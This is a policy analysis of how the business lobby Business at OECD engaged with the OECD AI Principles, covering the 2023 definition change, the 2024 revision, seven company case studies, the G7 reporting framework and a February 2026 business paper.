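The Principles did not replace law in Europe. Gorgol told the November 2019 session that data protection and consumer law already applied to AI, and that the incoming Commission would present an AI initiative within its first 100 days. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the EU's AI Act, which uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, as an example of how binding law can adopt terms from soft law.

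The criticism is harder to dismiss in the United States, which had no general federal law on AI when it endorsed the Principles, though many things other than an OECD text could explain the lack of one. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American regulation, finds that such voluntary principles have "limited direct effect" but help persuade officials, state lawmakers and companies. It also treats the OECD's call for AI systems to "function appropriately" as a basis for challenging products that cannot do what their makers claim.

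## Business at OECD and the 2024 revision

The OECD changed the Recommendation twice within six months, replacing the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and amending all ten Principles in May 2024. Business at OECD had wanted one of the main additions, a call for compatible rules across countries, since at least 2018. The public documents do not show what part it played in either change.

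### How governments revised the text

The digital committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, in a joint session with the Working Party on AI Governance, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. It adds "content" to predictions, recommendations and decisions, which makes clear that it covers generative AI. Objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", so a system can qualify even if nobody wrote its goal down. According to the OECD report to ministers of April 2024, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the EU's AI Act both adopted this definition, so it helps determine which systems those rules cover.

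In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the working party's delegates. Most who replied said that adhering to the Recommendation had helped them, but some found the values too general to turn easily into practical measures. The chart of the opportunities that governments saw in advanced AI is based on only 17 replies, and the chart of risks on seven, although 46 countries adhered to the Recommendation at the time.

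The committee and its working party then prepared the report to ministers, which found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed updates. The report is dated 24 April 2024, and ministers adopted the revised text on 3 May. Officials had probably done any real negotiating over the wording earlier.

The report does not mention Business at OECD or any consultation of business, and it attributes the questionnaire answers to adhering governments. Business had other channels for giving its views. A network of more than 400 experts from all stakeholder groups advises the working party, and the OECD linked the new wording on responsible business conduct to discussions in the network's group on risk and accountability. Business at OECD also advises the digital committee, so it may well have commented there. Neither the report nor the background note to the OECD Recommendation records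 what anyone from business said.

No separate comment by Business at OECD on the draft revision appears to be public. This may be partly because OECD committees differ in how they publish their papers. The competition committee, for example, releases the contributions it receives, including Business at OECD's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), which is about competition rather than the Principles.

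Business at OECD came closest to commenting on the revision in its statement to the May 2024 ministerial meeting, where it asked for "coherent, interoperable frameworks" for new technology, including AI. It also repeated its older call for regulatory impact assessments and for evaluation of rules after adoption.

### New expectations of companies

The 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management from robustness, security and safety to accountability (1.5) because, as the OECD explained, they apply to all the values. A company following the revised text would therefore keep records and assess risks to show that a system is fair or respects privacy, as well as that it works safely. The revision also adds labour rights and intellectual property rights to the list of risks. It narrows "bias" to "harmful bias", so companies need not treat every statistical skew as a fault.

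Under the revised 1.5, AI actors should also adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for the expectation that companies deal with the harm their operations and business relationships may cause. In 2019 the phrase appeared only in the preamble. Companies should now do this partly by co-operating with suppliers, users and others "as appropriate". The report to ministers gives hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model might ask that firm how it tested for bias, and warn employers who buy the tool about uses to avoid.

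Principle 1.4 now states that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD linked this change to the debate at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 about humans losing control of AI. The new clause partly matches the shutdown obligation in civil society's Universal Guidelines, but it doesn't specify whether the developer or the company running the system should provide the mechanism.

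The 2019 safety principle already covered foreseeable misuse. Principle 1.2 now adds safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose" and from misuse, whether intentional or not. A developer that followed this principle could not rely on its terms of use alone when a customer used a general-purpose model for an unintended purpose. How much the developer should do still depends on the context and the state of the art.

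The 2024 revision widened the disclosure expected under principle 1.3 but also weakened it. Companies should now describe a system's capabilities and limitations, and include the sources of its data when they explain how it reached a result. But they need to give a plain explanation of a result only "where feasible and useful", a condition absent from the 2019 text. People harmed by a result should still receive information that lets them challenge it, though that information no longer has to be easy to understand or cover the factors and logic involved. An applicant refused a loan by a bank's model would therefore have a weaker case for a plain explanation. That suits business, but the report to ministers proposed only "some clarifications" to 1.3 and gave no reason for the new condition, so its origin is unknown.

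Two additions concern false information. AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" while respecting freedom of expression, and there should be mechanisms, "where technically feasible", to strengthen information integrity. The Recommendation does not prescribe a method, such as labelling AI-generated images.

The change closest to a business request is addressed to governments. In 2019 Business at OECD asked for interoperable policy frameworks, but the Council referred only to technical standards for interoperable AI. Under the revised 2.3, governments should co-operate "to promote interoperable governance and policy environments" and adopt "outcome-based approaches", which set a goal and leave companies some choice in how to reach it. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the revised Principles would provide "a blueprint for global interoperability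 on AI policy". *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes the aim as national regulations that are "different but not conflicting".

By the tests applied to the 2019 text, this is a better case for business influence than most, since the request came years earlier and the wording moved towards it. But governments also wanted interoperability. Several had told the OECD that they valued the Principles for fostering it, and the report to ministers called compatible governance a core part of the OECD's mandate. Countries had also begun to propose quite different AI laws, which gave both officials and companies a reason to worry about conflicts.

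### Seven companies' tools

Business at OECD had already worked on the difficulty that governments reported in 2023 with putting general values into practice. A project it began in 2021 led to its *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (2022), which has case studies of Amazon Web Services, AXA, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. The paper is dated 7 March 2022. Business at OECD announced it publicly on 5 July in *Implementing OECD AI principles* (2022), although a workshop description for the Internet Governance Forum, *Realizing Trustworthy AI through Stakeholder Collaboration* (2022), gives the date as May.

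The business nominees to the 2018 expert group had links to three of these companies: IBM, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook). One nominee, Barry O'Brien of IBM, later chaired the business AI steering group.

Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, and the researcher Pal Boza developed the case studies from structured interviews. They asked each company about one tool or practice and matched it to the values. AXA's tool, the Fairness Compass, is a decision tree that leads a team to one of several statistical definitions of fairness. In a fictional example, an employer wants a system that helps with promotions to treat men and women fairly. The team first asks whether a policy such as a quota applies, then answers questions about its data and about which errors matter most. It arrives at "equalized opportunities", under which the system is equally likely to identify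 a man or a woman who merits promotion. The team records its reasons so that others can question the choice later. The tool does not make the model meet the chosen definition, and in 2022 it worked only for systems that sort cases into classes.

Meta's example was a feature that tells Facebook users why they are seeing a particular post or advertisement. The lesson was that transparency does not guarantee an explanation, because a long, exact list of signals may help an ordinary user less than an approximate account.

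Business at OECD asked regulators to accept different ways of implementing the Principles, such as demonstrating transparency by documenting company practices. It also wanted rules that let companies use sensitive data, such as gender and age, to find and correct bias. The case studies offer limited support for this advice because they rely on companies' accounts of their own tools and include no independent test of whether the tools made any product fairer or safer. AXA's team, however, thought that a bare legal requirement of "fairness" was "too general" and that industry needed clear guidance.

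### Voluntary reporting

On 7 February 2025, the G7 launched an international reporting framework for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The framework is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders started in May 2023 under Japan's presidency and which had already produced a code of conduct for these developers. Participating companies describe what they do to reduce risks in a common format, so that outsiders can compare their practices. The OECD helped the G7 develop the framework, drawing on information from leading AI developers.

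Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (14 April 2025) describes the framework as a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. It also stresses that companies report "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". Business has supported this form of transparency most readily. Its weakness is that a developer with poor practices can decline to report.

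### The February 2026 paper

Business at OECD commented at length on the revised Recommendation in *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost two years after the revision was adopted. It welcomed the 2024 text for reinforcing commitments to "transparency, information integrity and responsible business conduct", three areas where the revision expects more of companies. This shows that business found the additions acceptable, but not that it had asked for them.

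Business at OECD wants AI regulation to take a "tiered, risk-based and precise approach" that builds on existing laws and standards. Companies' responsibilities would depend on their role in the AI value chain, and the precautions they take would depend on the actual risk. For example, a system that scores loan applicants would face more checks than one that sorts email. Small firms would get standard compliance kits and their own tracks in regulatory sandboxes.

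The paper also sets out why business opposes data localisation. Developers draw training data from many countries, so limits on transfers can leave them with unrepresentative datasets and less accurate models. Fraud and cyberattacks also cross borders, and a detection system trained in one country may miss a pattern known in another. Business at OECD accepts that openness should not become "a race to the bottom" in data protection, and suggests that governments agree on baseline requirements.

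The paper lists data localisation and mandated disclosure of model weights or source code as barriers to the spread of AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Business at OECD does support the responsible, voluntary release of open-weight models. The paper does not discuss whether a regulator investigating harm might need access to weights or code that a company prefers to keep secret. The Recommendation does not require companies to publish either.

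Intellectual property is a harder issue for Business at OECD, because it represents both companies that train AI on creative work and companies that own such work. Its paper calls for strong protection of rights and "lawful access to high-quality data", without settling whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted material. The published PDF still contains an earlier draft's file name, which begins with "Disney comment" and suggests that at least one major rights holder commented on the paper.

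Set beside the January 2019 statement, the paper shows how far business's requests and the Recommendation have moved.

| Subject | Business at OECD, January 2019 | Recommendation since 2024 | Business at OECD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | None before technologies reach market maturity | Review of rules; outcome-based approaches | Risk-based rules built on existing law |
| Compatible rules | Interoperable policy frameworks | Interoperable governance and policy environments | The same, with mutual recognition of product checks |
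| Intellectual property | Effective and predictable protection | Infringement listed as a risk to manage | Clear and predictable protection, alongside open-source models |
| Data across borders | Free flow | No provision | Free flow with safeguards; no localisation rules |
| Company disclosure | No specific request on AI | Capabilities, limitations and, where feasible, data sources | Explainable tools, but no forced release of weights or code |
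| Work | Skills; diverse forms of work on an equal footing | Skills, social dialogue and social protection | Skills and social dialogue; nothing on types of contract |

Business at OECD has changed its position most on regulation. By 2026 the European Union had an AI Act in force, and Business at OECD was no longer asking governments to wait. It wanted rules that were proportionate and flexible but also "enforceable". Its views on data, intellectual property and compatible rules have hardly changed. It has also taken up subjects that reflect the growth of AI since 2019, including computing capacity, electricity supply and agents that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The 2026 paper does not mention types of employment contract, but this may mean little because the paper covers only AI.

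### Due diligence and later statements

Responsible business conduct is the part of the revision most likely to cause friction. Companies usually practise it through due diligence, which means looking for harm in their own operations and supply chains, acting on it and reporting what they did. In its 2024 statement to ministers, Business at OECD said it was "strongly committed" to responsible conduct but warned against "overly complex or duplicative due diligence and reporting requirements".

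Adhering governments had told the OECD that they wanted practical help with the Principles, including due diligence guidance for AI, which the OECD has since issued. Business at OECD does not appear to have responded publicly to the guidance, and the February 2026 paper does not discuss it. The 2024 warning was general, but it suggests that business would judge the guidance partly by how well it fits with reports companies already have to write.

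Later statements have kept to the themes of the February paper. Ulrik Knudsen of the software company Netcompany, who co-chairs Business at OECD's own digital policy committee, attended the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Business at OECD says it used a meeting there of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, to call for proportionate regulation and investment in computing capacity, data access and skills. As of December 2026, no newer statement on the Principles themselves appears to be public. The Council has asked the digital committee to report on the Recommendation again by May 2029, and that review gives business another chance to contribute.
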